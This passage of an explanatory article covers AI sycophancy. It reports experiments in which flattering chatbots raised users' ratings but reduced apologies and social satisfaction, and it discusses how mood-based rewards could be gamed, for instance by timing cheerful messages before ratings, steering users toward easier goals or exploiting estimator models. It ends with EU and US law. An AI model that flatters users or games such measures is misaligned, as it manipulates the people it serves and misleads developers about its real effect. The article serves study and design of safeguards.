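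The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and half to one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1.0 points more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use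 it again.

In the other two experiments, people imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The reply's effect on their judgement did not differ significantly between those told that a person had written it and those told that an AI had. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people who received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the flattering one.

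These experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral group, so some of the gap could come from the critical AI making people feel guiltier than they otherwise would have. The comparison is still relevant to a company choosing between the two versions. The company would see better ratings and more returning users for the flattering version, but it wouldn't know that those users apologized less.

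The five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* included a neutral AI. One experiment, with 592 participants, measured how much effort people expected to need for a conversation with someone they knew. The sycophantic group expected more effort than the neutral group, but the difference was small (0.18 standard deviations). A random person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than a random person from the neutral group about 55% of the time. The sycophantic group also felt more strongly that they had already talked about their personal situation enough. The researchers didn't check whether the conversations took place or how they went.

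In a three-week study of longer-term effects, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group felt better after their conversations than the neutral group and found the conversations more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their social lives outside the study (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in general emotional well-being. The difference in satisfaction was small and the measure was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

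A reward based on how people felt at the end of each conversation would have favoured the sycophantic version in this study, and would not have captured the lower satisfaction with other people.

Letting users pick the assistant's style wouldn't necessarily help. In a further study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A designer who wants to respect users' choices therefore has to decide which ones to prioritize. Someone may prefer the flattering assistant and also want to make up with her brother, without knowing that the two conflict.

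### Better measures and their loopholes

Designers could measure outcomes that take longer to appear or that users define for themselves. A system trained on either kind of measure could exploit it too.

| Target | Possible measure | How the score could rise without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling better over time | Mood ratings at random times over the next few days | A cheerful message arrives just before each rating |
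| Reaching a chosen state | The gap between the feeling the user asked for and the one she reports | The assistant talks her into an easier goal |
| Coping without the AI | Recovery from upsets during a planned break | She avoids anything that might upset her |

A rating from the next afternoon would reflect the meeting with the manager as well as the film, but also the weather, the commute and everything else, so a company would need many users to see the assistant's effect. If people's ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 6,300 people in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points, which is feasible for a company with millions of users. The company would have to choose the times of the ratings at random, hide those times from the assistant, and follow up with people who stopped using the product.

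Stated goals are easier to collect, but an assistant can also influence them more easily. If the employee wants her anger at 5 in the meeting, the assistant could ask, "Would it be enough to feel a bit calmer?" If she agreed, she could meet the new goal by watching a film. Recording her goal on a separate form before the conversation would prevent this, but she may have a good reason to change her mind as she talks. The designers could record both her original and revised goals, and look for assistants whose users keep changing their goals to easier ones.

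Planned breaks from the assistant come closest to measuring unaided coping, but they are also the most demanding for users. People who fear they can't manage without the assistant may refuse to take one, so a company that counted only those who finished would overestimate how well its users cope. It should choose at random whom to invite and report how many declined. An assistant could also score well by encouraging users to avoid difficult conversations, since someone who never confronts her manager has fewer upsets to recover from. Designers would need to measure what people attempted as well as how quickly they recovered.

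Asking people all these questions is a nuisance, so companies may prefer to have a model estimate the answers. These estimates are still rough. In *SENSE-7* (2025), automatic estimates of how empathetic users had found an AI correlated with the users' own ratings at about 0.37. Training an assistant on such estimates would bring back the original problem, because it could learn to give responses that the estimating model scores highly.

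A safer approach is to leave at least one good measure out of the training and use it only as a check. But the check becomes less reliable as the company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a company tests 50 equally good versions of an assistant, and each version's average score has a standard error of 0.1 points. The best-looking version will appear about 0.22 points better than average by luck alone. If the company releases that version and repeats the process every month, the check has become another reward. Testing the winner again on new users would correct for the luck, but it wouldn't catch a version that had found a way to raise the score without helping users.

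### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act sets the broadest legal limits. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it doesn't apply to inferences from what a person writes. An employer in the EU can't use an assistant to detect anger in an employee's voice on a team call, but the ban doesn't stop a chatbot from detecting it in her messages.

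Elsewhere, companies may use biometric emotion recognition in the EU, but since August 2026 they have had to tell people about it. The Act also classes such systems as high-risk, which will bring stricter duties from December 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties.

The Act separately bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and it bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Both bans apply only when the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that pushed a desperate user into ruinous spending might meet that standard, but one that made millions of people slightly less willing to apologise probably wouldn't.

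In the United States, the most specific rules come from the states. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue. An early draft would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps gamblers playing, but legislators removed that provision.

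A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly by whether it asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions. Illinois goes further on therapy. Since August 2025 it has prohibited licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states, and it doesn't allow companies to offer therapy by AI alone.

None of these state laws limits what a company may reward its model for. An assistant could comply with all of California's rules, including the reminders, even if its developer trained it to maximise mood scores. Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as an unregulated harm and suggest that regulators require behavioural tests before a model's release, such as measuring how often it endorses actions most people would condemn. Regulators would need to change the test cases regularly, since a developer could train a model to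 criticise the people in a published set of Reddit posts and flatter everyone else.
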